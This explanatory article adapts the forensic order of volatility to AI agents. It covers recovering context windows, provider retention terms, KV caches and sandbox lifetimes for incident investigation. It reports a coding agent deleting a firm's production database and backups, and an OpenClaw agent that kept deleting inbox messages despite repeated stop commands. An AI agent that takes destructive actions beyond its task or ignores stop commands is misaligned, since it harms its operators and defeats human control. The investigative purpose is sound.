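# Order of Volatility for AI Agent Evidence: Context Windows, Sandboxes and Session Memory

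## What is an order of volatility, and where does an AI agent keep its state?

An order of volatility is a ranking of evidence by how soon it will disappear. Investigators of computer incidents use it to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Processor registers change many millions of times a second, main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and a file on disk may sit untouched for years. A responder who starts with the disk will usually lose the more fragile evidence. The best-known statement of the rule is RFC 3227, a ten-page guide for system administrators published in 2002.

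The rule also applies to AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. When an agent does damage, investigators want to know what text the model had as input, what the agent did, and who gave it permission. Some records of this last only minutes. The records are also spread across more places than they would be on an ordinary computer, and several of those places may belong to other companies.

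### Why the soonest to vanish comes first

The rule is justified mostly by how long each kind of evidence lasts and how long it takes to save. Suppose a list of running processes stays accurate for ten minutes and takes one minute to save, while the data on disk lasts a week and takes two hours to copy. A responder who copies the disk first loses the process list, but saving the list first delays the disk copy by only a minute and loses nothing.

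The lifetime of a piece of evidence is how long it survives if nobody acts to preserve it. If any collection order saves everything, collecting from the shortest lifetime to the longest does too. If a successful order has a longer-lived item just before a shorter-lived one, swapping them still saves both. The shorter-lived item is now collected earlier, so it is still saved. Collection of the longer-lived item now finishes when collection of the other used to finish. That moment was within the shorter lifetime, so it is also within the longer one. Repeating such swaps sorts the whole list from shortest lifetime to longest.

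The argument assumes that responders know the lifetimes and have time to save everything. When they don't, going strictly by lifetime can use up the available minutes on fragile, uninformative evidence while decisive evidence expires. The rule ranks evidence by lifetime without accounting for its value, which is a real limitation with agents.

### RFC 3227 and its history

RFCs (Requests for Comments) are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, publishes its work. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, the document that became RFC 3227, offered this order, from most to least volatile:

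1. processor registers and cache
2. the routing table, the ARP cache (which matches network addresses to hardware), the process table, kernel statistics and main memory
3. temporary file systems
4. disk
5. relevant logs and monitoring data held on other machines
6. the physical configuration and the layout of the network
7. archival media, such as backup tapes

RFC 3227, "Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving", presents its seven-step order of volatility as an example for "a typical system". It gives no lifetimes for the steps, and its collection procedure tells responders to "obtain the relevant order of volatility" for each system involved rather than apply the example to all of them.

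The list also changed during drafting. An early draft of *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* from March 2000 (Brezinski and Killalea, 2000) ranked five kinds of evidence, with memory as its own step and disk last. The July draft added physical configuration and an instruction to find each system's own order. The final version merged memory into the step above it and added remote logs and archival media. An undated list from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, separates memory again, puts swap space (disk that serves as overflow memory) beside temporary files, and leaves out physical configuration. The lists differed slightly even for ordinary computers, which forensic examiners had studied for years.

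No later RFC has replaced RFC 3227. In December 2026, the IETF's *BCP 55* page still listed it as the only document in that Best Current Practice.

The idea is older than the RFC, and forensics writers usually credit it to Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who taught a computer forensics class in the 1990s. The RFC cites their 1999 class handouts, but only as the source of the Coroner's Toolkit, a set of scripts that automate evidence collection.

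Venema also measured how long data lasts, and his results complicate any simple ranking. His 2005 lecture slides, *Forensic Discovery*, report how quickly the contents of deleted files disappeared on three machines. The half-life ranged from 12 days on one to 35 on another. If the decay were steady, about 18% of the deleted data would survive after 30 days on the first machine and about 55% on the second, yet the RFC's list would class both simply as "disk". Deleted data could even outlast the data in existing files, because programs keep rewriting existing files but leave deleted data alone until they need the space. Data in memory also survived more than expected. After logging off from a Windows machine, Venema recovered 99.6% of the plain text of an encrypted file from a dump of its memory.

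Fairbanks and Garfinkel, in *Factors Affecting Data Decay* (2012), compared data decay to radioactive decay, but thought that too many processes affected the rate to quantify it in general yet. They still considered a rough estimate worth having because it helps an examiner set priorities and judge whether missing data was lost through routine operation or a deliberate effort to destroy evidence. The second use matters a good deal for agents because they routinely discard records.

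Brezinski and Killalea also give warnings, which may be more useful for agents than the list itself. Responders should finish collecting evidence before they analyse it or shut the system down, partly because an attacker may have rigged the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. They should change as little as possible, including file access times, which rules out some ordinary copying programs. They should also cut off outside influences on the system, but carefully, because disconnecting a machine from the network can trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes the evidence once the machine is offline.

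### One pass through an agent's loop

To apply this to an agent, a responder has to know what the agent's software does from moment to moment. The model usually runs on the servers of a model provider, the company that receives each request and returns the model's answer. A program called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps the session going. A session is one continuous run of the agent, from start to end or timeout. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

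1. The harness assembles the context. It gathers instructions from configuration files, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder and the user's message. The context window is all the text given to the model for one response.
2. The harness calls the model by sending this material to the provider. The provider's server adds a system message of its own and arranges the parts into the final prompt, so the harness never holds the exact text that the model reads.
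3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a shell command. The harness runs the tool, either in a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine) or through some outside service.
4. The harness stores the result by adding the request and its output to the conversation, and then calls the model again.

Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the final answer, and a turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

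Codex resends the entire conversation with each call because OpenAI designed each request to work without anything stored from earlier ones. An investigator with a copy of the last request before an accident would therefore have nearly everything the model had read up to that point. But the harness receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block that only the provider can open. And when the conversation grows past a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the older material with something shorter. In the current version of Codex, that replacement includes another encrypted item.

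The provider also holds the KV cache, which contains intermediate results from earlier calls. To save work, its servers reuse these results when a new call begins with the same text. The cache sits in the memory of the accelerator chips that run the model, and it is about the closest thing an agent has to the registers at the top of the RFC's list.

The loop makes "collect first, analyse later" harder to follow, because the obvious way to learn why an agent did something, asking it, can destroy evidence. Each question lengthens the conversation and can push it past the threshold for compaction. The harness then drops the messages the investigator wanted to see from the context, and they are lost unless something else has stored them.

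### Where the state lies

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A company uses a coding agent to maintain its web shop. A model provider hosts the model. The harness runs on one of the company's own servers and carries out commands in a sandbox that the company rents from a cloud vendor. The agent has a scratchpad, which here is a notes file in the sandbox's project folder. It keeps what it learned in earlier sessions in a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. At 14:00 the agent receives an access token, a credential that lets it act on the company's database for one hour. At 14:20, while clearing out test data, it deletes the live customer table, and somebody notices at 14:35.

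In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The company's founder said that a single request to the hosting company had caused the deletion, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026).

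At 14:35, then, the evidence in the example lies in seven places.

| Place | What lies there | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The final prompt, the KV cache, any logs of requests and answers | The provider |
| Harness | The working copy of the conversation, tool calls in progress, settings | The company |
| Sandbox | Running processes, memory, temporary files | The company, with the cloud vendor's tools, while the sandbox exists |
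| Files | The transcript (the saved record of messages, tool calls and results) on the harness's disk; the notes file in the sandbox | The company |
| Memory store | The text in the vector store and the index for searching it | The company, or the vendor that hosts the store |
| Identity service | Records of which token went to which agent, and when it expires | The company's administrators |
| Outside services | The database's own logs and backups, and the effects of the deletion | Whoever runs each service |

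The table describes one way of building an agent. Other designs combine several of these places into one, which changes how long the evidence survives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put the session's records, the harness and the sandbox in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session got stuck, an engineer had to investigate by opening a shell inside the container, which often held customers' data, so in practice the team could not debug it. The engineers then separated the parts. An append-only log outside the harness now holds the session's events, a crashed harness can restart from the last event, and the credentials for connected tools stay in a vault that code in the sandbox cannot reach.

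This determines whether an investigator finds a full log after a crash or nothing. The older arrangement remains common. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that harnesses often share a container with the files they work on, and that "when the container dies, the run dies with it."

This separation also means that killing a sandbox can destroy evidence without stopping the agent. In Anthropic's newer design, the harness treats a dead container as a failed tool call and passes the error back to the model, which can try again in a fresh container. Suppose the web shop's agent works like that, and a responder kills its sandbox at 14:36. The memory, the temporary files and probably the notes file are gone, and the agent may carry on in a new sandbox with 24 minutes left on its token. The RFC's warning against early shutdown clearly applies here, although it was not written with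 this kind of restart in mind.

Their list fits less well because it ranks disk fourth of seven, as something that can wait until responders have dealt with memory. A sandbox's disk may vanish at the same instant as its memory, while the transcript on the harness's disk may last for months. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that AI systems need their own order for roughly this reason. They say the evidence is spread across the stages of running and training a model, and that storage media are a poor guide to how fast it decays.

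The RFC's procedure carries over much better. Brezinski and Killalea had responders first list every system involved, then work through each in its own order of volatility, with different people handling different systems in parallel. For the web shop, one person can ask the model provider to preserve its request logs while a colleague copies the sandbox and a third exports the identity service's records. None of them has to wait for the others, so short-lived evidence in one place is less likely to be lost while someone collects evidence from another. Responders still have to decide what to collect first within each place, and work on one place may disturb another.

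They also told responders to record how far each system's clock had drifted. This matters more with seven places and several owners than with one computer, because the investigator has to merge the logs into one timeline to work out what caused what. In an incident as fast as the one at PocketOS, a ten-second difference between two clocks could make the deletion appear to come before the command that triggered it.

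## How much of a context window can be recovered after the fact?

Investigators usually want the text the model was reading when it acted more than anything else in those seven places. They can normally rebuild most of it, but rarely the exact wording from start to finish. The harness assembles a fresh context for every call and discards it afterwards, leaving only the parts, which are stored in different places and may have changed since. The quality of the reconstruction depends mostly on whether the harness kept the original messages and on what the company has agreed with its model provider.

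### How the harness assembles a request

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, runs on the user's own computer and can send emails, control a browser and manage files. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, read its source code, then ran it on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. Their findings, together with Bolin's description of Codex, give the steps behind a single call:

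1. The harness writes a system prompt from files in the agent's workspace. In OpenClaw these files set the agent's name, personality and safety limits, and one of them holds selected memories.
2. It adds skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, and definitions of the tools that the model may call.
3. It adds the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. If the harness has compacted the conversation, a summary stands in for the older part.
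4. It adds the new message. One that arrives through Telegram carries a header with the sender's name and the time.
5. It sends all this to the model provider, which makes its own additions.

The context then grows as the agent works. OpenClaw instructs its agent to read its two most recent daily notes at the start of a session, and the agent can also search its stored memories by meaning. Any text it retrieves is added to the conversation and sent to the model with the next call.

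None of these steps requires anyone to save the finished text. Saving it can look redundant to a developer because nearly every part already exists in some file, and it also puts customers' private data in one more place. Storage cost is a weak reason not to save it. A session of 200 calls, averaging 80,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters each in English) per call, comes to about 64 megabytes of text.

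However, Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps no persistent copy of the assembled context, and that the parts it is built from, such as memory and settings, may change between an incident and the examination. OpenClaw sometimes saves a report of which files went into the prompt and how many characters came from each, but the report may be missing or cover only the latest state. Gruber and Hilgert suggest rebuilding earlier versions of the files from the transcript, which records a file's contents when the agent reads or edits it. The transcript doesn't record edits that a person makes outside the agent. In the web shop, an employee who sees the damage at 14:35 might add "never delete live tables" to the agent's instruction file. An investigator who copies that file at 15:00 would find a rule that the model didn't have when the damage occurred.

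Running the agent again won't establish what it read the first time. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could and still couldn't get OpenClaw to behave identically across runs. The same request for a reminder could produce either a scheduled job or an edit to a file of periodic tasks. They attributed the variation to random sampling in the model, small differences in the assembled context, and replies from outside services. Because there are several possible causes, a different result on the second run is only weak evidence that the first context was different.

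### Where partial copies survive

While the harness is running, its memory holds the working conversation, which is the closest thing to the full context that the company controls. This copy disappears when the process ends. The transcript on disk normally lasts much longer, but an investigator may have to look elsewhere for the system prompt and tool definitions. OpenClaw, for instance, writes the list of available tools to a separate runtime log without naming the session, so the investigator has to match the list to the session by time.

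Many companies also run monitoring software that records a trace, a timed list of each model call and tool call. Depending on the settings, traces can hold the full text of a request or only metadata such as token counts and durations. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers can have traces sent to a monitoring service of their choice, whose own retention rules then apply. An investigator may therefore need to contact that service's provider as well.

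Network captures are of limited use when the traffic is encrypted. Walker and colleagues recorded the traffic of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. According to Gruber and Hilgert, they captured encrypted connections to OpenAI and did not try to decrypt them. A company can read requests in transit only if a proxy that decrypts the traffic was already running before the incident.

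Screenshots of the chat capture even less. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the text marked as the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls, so a user can watch the whole conversation without seeing most of what the model read.

### What the model providers keep

The provider receives the whole request, so its logs can be the best surviving copy of the context window. With a harness that works like Codex, the last request logged before a compaction still contains everything the compaction removed.

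A provider's reason for keeping a request affects who can retrieve it. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs to enforce its policies and, separately, "application state" to support features such as stored conversations. A customer can normally retrieve application state directly but needs OpenAI's cooperation to get anything from the abuse logs.

Anthropic has published two different defaults for how long it keeps API data. In June 2026, its *How long do you store my organization's data?* stated that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. By November, its developer documentation gave the default as retaining no conversation content, except for its most capable models. The policy may have changed in between. A customer with an incident should ask Anthropic rather than rely on either document.

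Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families, on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule exists because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. The rule also means that an accident involving one of these models should leave a record even at a company that normally has zero retention, unless Anthropic has exempted that company.

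Google's logging rules depend on the service. Developers who call Gemini directly get logs they can read, which are now on by default for many calls, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. Google also keeps separate records to detect abuse. On its business platform, the equivalent developer log is off until the customer enables it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, although Google Cloud may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious.

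Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, follows each model's own retention policy unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions for particular models. Microsoft describes what its Foundry service stores but doesn't give a retention period in days. The table lists the main terms, mostly as they stood in the second half of 2026.

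| Service | Kept by default | Under zero-retention or similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; Responses API state for at least 30 days | No customer content in abuse logs, apart from rare safety exceptions; Responses API storage off; some other features still store data |
| Anthropic API | No conversation content; 30 days for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families | Nothing on disk after the response; up to 2 years for flagged content |
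| Google, Gemini API | Developer logs for up to 55 days in newer projects and for all Interactions API calls; abuse records for 55 days | Project owners can switch off their own logs |
| Google Cloud, Agent Platform | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; all traffic to Claude Fable and Mythos for up to 30 days; Interactions API state | The customer must disable each kind of storage, and can't always do so |
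| AWS, Bedrock | Nothing for many models; all Claude Fable traffic and flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days | Nothing in durable storage; Bedrock blocks models that require retention |
| Microsoft, Foundry | A sample of prompts where it detects signs of abuse; message history for features that need it | Approved customers can stop storage for human review |

Most of these figures are maximums. A provider that states a retention period of "up to 30 days" has committed to deleting the data by day 30 but may delete it sooner. OpenAI's "at least 30 days" for stored responses is unusual because it gives investigators a minimum to plan around.

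More evidence may also exist than a customer's settings suggest. On Bedrock, developers can turn off storage in a request, and AWS may still retain the text for safety review in a form that the customer can't retrieve. On Google Cloud, the same setting doesn't produce zero retention for OpenAI's flagship models, and an approval obtained directly from OpenAI doesn't carry over. After an incident, this retention, which companies usually think of as a privacy problem, may mean that there is a copy nobody at the company knew about. The copy may also be somewhere unexpected, because Bedrock can process a request in another region and keep the retained text there.

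Retention periods vary widely even within one company. Anthropic's message threads feature comes close to storing a context as one object, because it holds the system prompt, the tools and the conversation together. However, it keeps them only in memory and deletes the thread no more than an hour after its last use. For organisations that use its Compliance API, Anthropic by default keeps transcripts for six years, including those of Claude Code sessions run on employees' own machines.

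In the web shop, if an agent on message threads last called the model at 14:36, nothing would remain there after 15:36. With OpenAI's Responses API on default settings, the company would have at least a month. Under zero-retention terms, the provider might have had nothing to preserve by 14:21. Any ranking that gives "provider logs" a fixed position will therefore be wrong for many companies, and a responder has to know the contract to judge how urgent the request is.

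### What disappears before anyone notices

Harnesses remove text from the context as part of normal operation. Compaction is the most drastic method. The following example uses invented numbers to show how it affects an investigation.

Suppose the web shop's harness compacts the context whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens, which it does at 14:10. The system prompt and tool definitions take up 12,000 tokens and the conversation takes up the other 148,000. Early in the conversation, an employee told the agent to delete only tables whose names begin with "test". The harness keeps the latest 8,000 tokens of conversation unchanged and replaces the other 140,000 with a 4,000-token summary that leaves out the employee's restriction. The context is now 24,000 tokens long. By 14:20 the agent has added 16,000 more, so the model is reading 40,000 tokens when it decides to delete the customer table.

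| | Transcript keeps the original messages | Transcript keeps only the compacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation that survives | 164,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
| Context just before compaction, 14:10 | All 160,000 tokens | 140,000 tokens missing |
| Context at the deletion, 14:20 | All 40,000 tokens | All 40,000 tokens |

Both columns assume that investigators find the 12,000 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions somewhere else.

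Investigators can establish what the model read just before the deletion, whether or not the harness overwrote the original messages. But if it did, about 85% of the conversation is gone, including the employee's restriction. The surviving text can't show whether the employee ever gave one, so investigators might well blame the employee for a fault in the harness.

Keeping the originals can also mislead an investigator, who may read the full transcript, overlook the compaction and conclude that the model had the restriction in its context at 14:20 and disregarded it. OpenClaw writes an entry into the transcript at each compaction, and Gruber and Hilgert advise investigators to look for these entries. Codex's compacted contexts are partly encrypted, so a company could have everything its harness sent and still be unable to read some of it.

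Clearing is a milder method, in which the harness or the provider drops old tool results and keeps the rest of the conversation. Anthropic offers it as an API feature for tool results and reasoning, and applies the edits as it processes each request. The harness's copy may therefore include material that the model no longer had. If a tool result from 14:05 showed that the table contained live customers, finding that result in the harness's records doesn't prove that the model could still read it at 14:20.

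An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which works in its own context and returns only a summary. If a malicious web page misled the sub-agent, the main agent's transcript would contain only what the summary included about the page. In OpenClaw, the sub-agent's own transcript often remains on disk, but Gruber and Hilgert point out that it labels the main agent's instructions "user", so they can look like requests from a person.

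Finally, the model's reasoning may never reach the company in readable form. OpenClaw records whatever the provider sends. For some models that is the full reasoning in plain text, but the flagship Claude and Gemini models provide only a summary and an encrypted block, as do Codex's models. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative. They also cite research, some of it by Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning often omitted cues that had shaped their answers. So even complete reasoning would only be a lead for an investigator to check against the rest of the context, and a summary is weaker evidence still.

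### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

A 2026 case depends on what a compaction removed. An OpenClaw agent was deleting messages from its operator's inbox and continued despite repeated stop commands until the operator killed the process at the machine. This account comes from *First Hours*, AI Investigations' guide to the first four hours after an AI incident, which bases some of its advice on the case.

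The operator saw the deletions, saw the stop commands fail and killed the process, but the cause is less certain. AI Investigations describes the accepted explanation as the operator's own reconstruction and treats "what did compaction delete?" as the central open question. It also classes the case as an "operator-only record", so even the sequence of events rests on one person's account.

According to AI Investigations, the answer lay in the live context, which is lost when the process ends. That may be too pessimistic for OpenClaw. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, it wrote the conversation to disk as it ran and marked each compaction. If the operator's version did the same, an investigator with the transcript could compare the messages before the compaction with the summary that replaced them and see whether an instruction was missing. The comparison would not show whether losing the instruction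 caused the deletions. To work that out, the investigator would also want to know what the model did with the stop commands, and its reasoning at that point may survive only as a summary.

Killing the process was reasonable while emails were disappearing. Suspending it would also have stopped the deletions and kept its memory intact.

### What a memory image can yield

A memory image is a copy of what a program, or a whole machine, holds in RAM at one moment. If an agent uses a hosted model, an image of the harness may contain the current conversation, tool calls in progress, results not yet written to disk, and access tokens. It won't contain the model's internal state, which is on the provider's machines.

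When the model runs locally, everything is on one computer. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three programs for running local models, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, each on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. He imaged the disks before and after installation, and ran the same ten scripted prompts on all six set-ups, including unique keywords he could search for later. During the chats he captured memory, using LiME on Linux and WinPmem on Windows. To test recovery from disk, he then shut the machines down normally and searched the disk images.

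| Program | What the disk still held |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and all the responses, with times and settings |
| Ollama | Every prompt typed at its command line, but no responses; its history file left out prompts sent through the API |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program; none of those typed in interactive mode |

The interactive llama.cpp sessions are the best argument here for taking a memory image first. Murtuza says that memory, or the part of it that the operating system has moved to disk, may be the only source for those prompts. But he gives recovery percentages only for disk, not for RAM, so the study offers much stronger evidence that the text isn't on the disk than that an examiner would find it in memory.

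According to Gruber and Hilgert, Walker and colleagues studied AutoGen, which kept its conversations only in memory, and found fragments of the model's responses in RAM for some tasks but not others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that current tools are poor at interpreting the data structures of AI frameworks in a memory image. An examiner can search for a known phrase, or for the fixed markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next, as Murtuza recommends, but it is harder to put the fragments back in the order the model read them.

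LM Studio also makes the exact context easy to capture live. One of its commands streams each prompt as the model receives it, including the formatting the program adds. This text can differ from the saved chat history. LM Studio doesn't save the stream, so the text is available afterwards only if someone was already directing it to a file before the incident.

A memory image of the web shop's harness would be most useful if the transcript kept only the compacted version. A program that discards old messages doesn't necessarily wipe the memory they occupied, so some of the missing 140,000 tokens might remain in memory until the program reuses the space. If the original messages are on disk, the image adds much less evidence.

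### The KV cache

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank accelerator chip memory first in their order of volatility, ahead of the context window. They call its recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools because it usually requires instruments in place before the incident. Even a responder who could recover this memory would mostly get a huge copy of the much smaller context window.

For every token in the context, each layer of the model computes keys and values, lists of numbers that later tokens use to look back at that one. The KV cache stores them. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (sets of keys and values that work in parallel), with 128 numbers in each list and two bytes per number. This is roughly the shape of a large open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. The initial 2 counts keys and values separately:

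2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 33 GB. As text, the same context is about 400 KB, some 80,000 times smaller.

The model computes the keys and values from the tokens and its weights, without any random step. Randomness comes afterwards, in the choice of the next token, and the saved answer already records that choice. Anyone with the exact tokens and the same model can therefore recompute the same cache, apart from small numerical differences that arise when the hardware adds numbers in a different order. Those differences could occasionally change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, but they are unlikely to explain why an agent deleted a database.

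Recomputing the cache requires the same model. With a closed model, only the provider can do this, and providers sometimes update or retire models without telling customers. Recording the exact model version at the time of an incident is therefore far more useful than trying to capture the cache.

If nobody kept the text, it could still be recovered from the cache. In the usual designs, a token's key in the first layer depends only on the token and its position in the sequence. Someone with the model could therefore identify the token at each position by testing every entry in the vocabulary against the stored key. In principle this would recover the final prompt exactly, including the provider's own additions, which the harness never had.

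There may be time to attempt this recovery. OpenAI may store keys and values in encrypted form on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud allows the same period and, for some models, moves the data to durable storage when memory fills up. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory and deletes it promptly when its set lifetime ends. OpenAI and Anthropic permit this caching even under zero-retention terms, so for some customers the cache could briefly be the provider's last trace of a context. Only the provider could attempt the recovery, and none of the three companies' retention terms offers it.

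The layer that Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank as the most volatile can therefore sometimes outlast the harness's memory by most of a day. This changes very little for the web shop's responders, because they can't reach the cache but can copy the conversation from their own server in seconds.

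## What is lost when a sandbox is reset or destroyed?

The web shop's conversation is stored on the company's server, but much of what the agent did with its tools is recorded only in the rented sandbox. How much of that record survives depends on how the sandbox stopped. A pause can keep everything, an ordinary stop usually keeps the files but loses the memory, and a deletion removes both. On several widely used services, the default settings destroy an unused sandbox within 20 minutes, which may be before anyone notices a problem.

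### What a sandbox holds

A sandbox starts from an image, a fixed template containing an operating system and some tools. Changes go into a separate writable layer on top. After an incident, this layer is the most useful part of the disk because it contains what has changed since the sandbox started: edited files, scripts the agent wrote, temporary files and installed packages. Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, stores only this difference from the original image in its disk snapshots, according to its *Snapshots* documentation. Installed packages are worth examining even when the transcript includes the install command. If a malicious package misled the agent, the publisher may since have changed or withdrawn it, so the sandbox may hold the only copy of the version that ran.

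Memory holds the running processes, their variables, any data they have decrypted and the state of their network connections. It also holds some temporary files, because Linux systems often keep a temporary folder in memory. If someone deletes a file on Linux while a program has it open, the file stays readable until the program closes it, so stopping the program completes the deletion.

Shell history, which investigators of ordinary computers rely on, is less useful in a sandbox. Bash, the most common Linux shell, normally saves history only for interactive sessions, and harnesses mostly run commands non-interactively, so the history file is likely to be empty.

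The web shop agent's scratchpad disappears with the sandbox's disk unless something copies it out. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a service that gives each shell command a new, empty output folder and returns only the files the command leaves at the top level of that folder. All other files stay in the container.

The transcript may still contain the notes, depending on how the agent wrote them. When Claude creates a file with Anthropic's text editor tool, the tool call includes the full text, and the result of a later edit lists the changed lines. An investigator can rebuild the notes from these. If a script writes the notes, the transcript contains only the script and whatever it printed, so notes compiled from a database query would be lost unless the script printed them.

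### Pause, stop, reset and deletion

Vendors use these words differently, but the outcomes mostly fall into four groups.

| Event | Processes and memory | Files on disk | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Saved | Saved | Usually cut |
| Stop | Lost | Usually saved | Lost |
| Reset | Lost | Replaced by the original image | Lost |
| Deletion | Lost | Lost | Lost |

An idle timeout can trigger any of the four. E2B, another sandbox company, lets customers choose between pausing and killing a sandbox when it times out. The default is to kill it, and a killed sandbox can't be restored.

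Even pausing an E2B sandbox disconnects outside clients, and Modal closes open network connections when it takes a memory snapshot. Data in transit is harder still to recover, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it third in their order of volatility, one place above the host machine's memory.

How a sandbox is stopped can also affect what is lost. Daytona's *Sandboxes* warns that a forced stop gives programs no chance to write out unsaved data. For Daytona's virtual machines, a June 2026 version of the document says that an ordinary stop pauses the machine and keeps its memory, while a forced stop discards it. A responder who forces a stop to save time could lose the memory and the last lines of a log.

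On Cloudflare, a sandbox's container stops after 10 idle minutes by default, and the next request starts a fresh one with none of the earlier state. On AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, calling a stopped session again also produces a new machine and, by default, a clean file system, according to AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)*. A responder who connects after such a reset finds a working sandbox with the right ID but an empty project folder, and could wrongly conclude that the agent left no files. Checking when the machine started would reveal the reset.

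### Containers and small virtual machines

A container is a group of processes that share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the host can treat its memory as one block, which makes it fairly simple to freeze the whole machine and write it to disk. Many agent services use microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly.

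Daytona's *Persistence* shows the difference most clearly. Daytona's container sandboxes can't pause, and they lose their memory whenever they stop. The customer has to stop a container before taking a snapshot of its disk, so saving the disk destroys the memory. Daytona's virtual machines can pause with memory intact, and a "hot" snapshot copies disk and memory while the machine runs. However, Daytona's programming libraries create only disk snapshots, so a hot snapshot requires a direct call to the company's API. A team that has practised only with the libraries would fail to save the memory.

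Daytona can also fork a virtual machine, which gives responders a working copy of its disk and memory in a second, independent machine. Forking also gives the original some protection from clean-up scripts, because Daytona blocks its deletion while the fork exists.

Whether a product is called a container or a virtual machine doesn't determine what a customer can recover. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes its container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", yet OpenAI discards the container's memory and files when it expires. AgentCore gives every session its own microVM and destroys it when the session ends. Modal takes memory snapshots of both its container-style sandboxes and its virtual machines, although it recommends the virtual machines.

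Modal's memory snapshots, which the company still calls experimental, have limits that matter in an incident. The customer must have enabled them when creating the sandbox, and taking one ends the sandbox. Modal also can't take a snapshot while a command started from outside the sandbox is still running, and harnesses usually run an agent's tools that way. If the agent is in the middle of a destructive command, the responder must kill the command or let it finish before taking a snapshot, so the snapshot can't capture the running process. There are ways to save a live process outside these services, but their side effects matter when deciding how to stop an agent.

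### How long current sandboxes last

The table gives the vendors' documented terms. The AgentCore timers come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, and the Modal timers come from Modal's *Sandboxes*. The other AgentCore entries rely partly on AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*.

| Service | Idle timeout | Maximum session | What persists afterwards | What the customer can copy | Date of terms |
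|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Code Interpreter | 20 minutes | None stated | Metadata only | Individual files, before expiry | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic code execution | About 5 minutes, then saved | 30 days from creation | Files; Python variables in some set-ups | Individual files | Nov 2026 |
| AWS AgentCore | 15 minutes | 8 hours; up to 14 days on its Instances option | Nothing, unless the customer adds storage | Files, by running shell commands | Timers Nov 2026; rest May 2026 |
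| Modal | None unless set | 5 minutes by default, 24 hours at most | Nothing, unless the customer turns on exit snapshots | Disk; memory if enabled at creation | Dec 2026 |
| E2B | None; a 5-minute timer runs by default | 24 hours (Pro) or 1 hour (Hobby) without a pause | Nothing by default; files and memory if set to pause | Disk and memory | Timers Dec 2026; pausing Nov 2026 |
| Daytona containers | 15 minutes | None by default | Files | Disk, after a stop | Dec 2026 |
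| Daytona virtual machines | 60 minutes | None by default | Files and memory | Disk and memory | Dec 2026 |

E2B's and Modal's default timers start when the sandbox does and keep running while the agent works, so a sandbox can disappear in the middle of a task. Daytona deletes GPU sandboxes, and any the customer has marked as ephemeral, as soon as they stop.

Anthropic's service saves a container after about five idle minutes, and a request that includes the container's ID restores it at any time within 30 days of its creation. The expiry time in the API's response is a shorter, rolling value, so a responder who trusts it might give up on a container that is still available. The ID matters more than the expiry time because a request without it runs in a new container. If a harness doesn't record container IDs, evidence can remain inaccessible for a month.

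Getting files out of that container is awkward for an investigator. Anthropic's documentation suggests asking Claude to copy a file into the output folder, which means using a model to collect evidence about a model's behaviour. A responder can do this in a new conversation that uses the old container's ID, which leaves the original conversation unchanged. Anthropic adds a signed label to images and other media as the customer downloads them, so the copy's checksum, the short code that investigators use to prove that two files are identical, won't match the original's.

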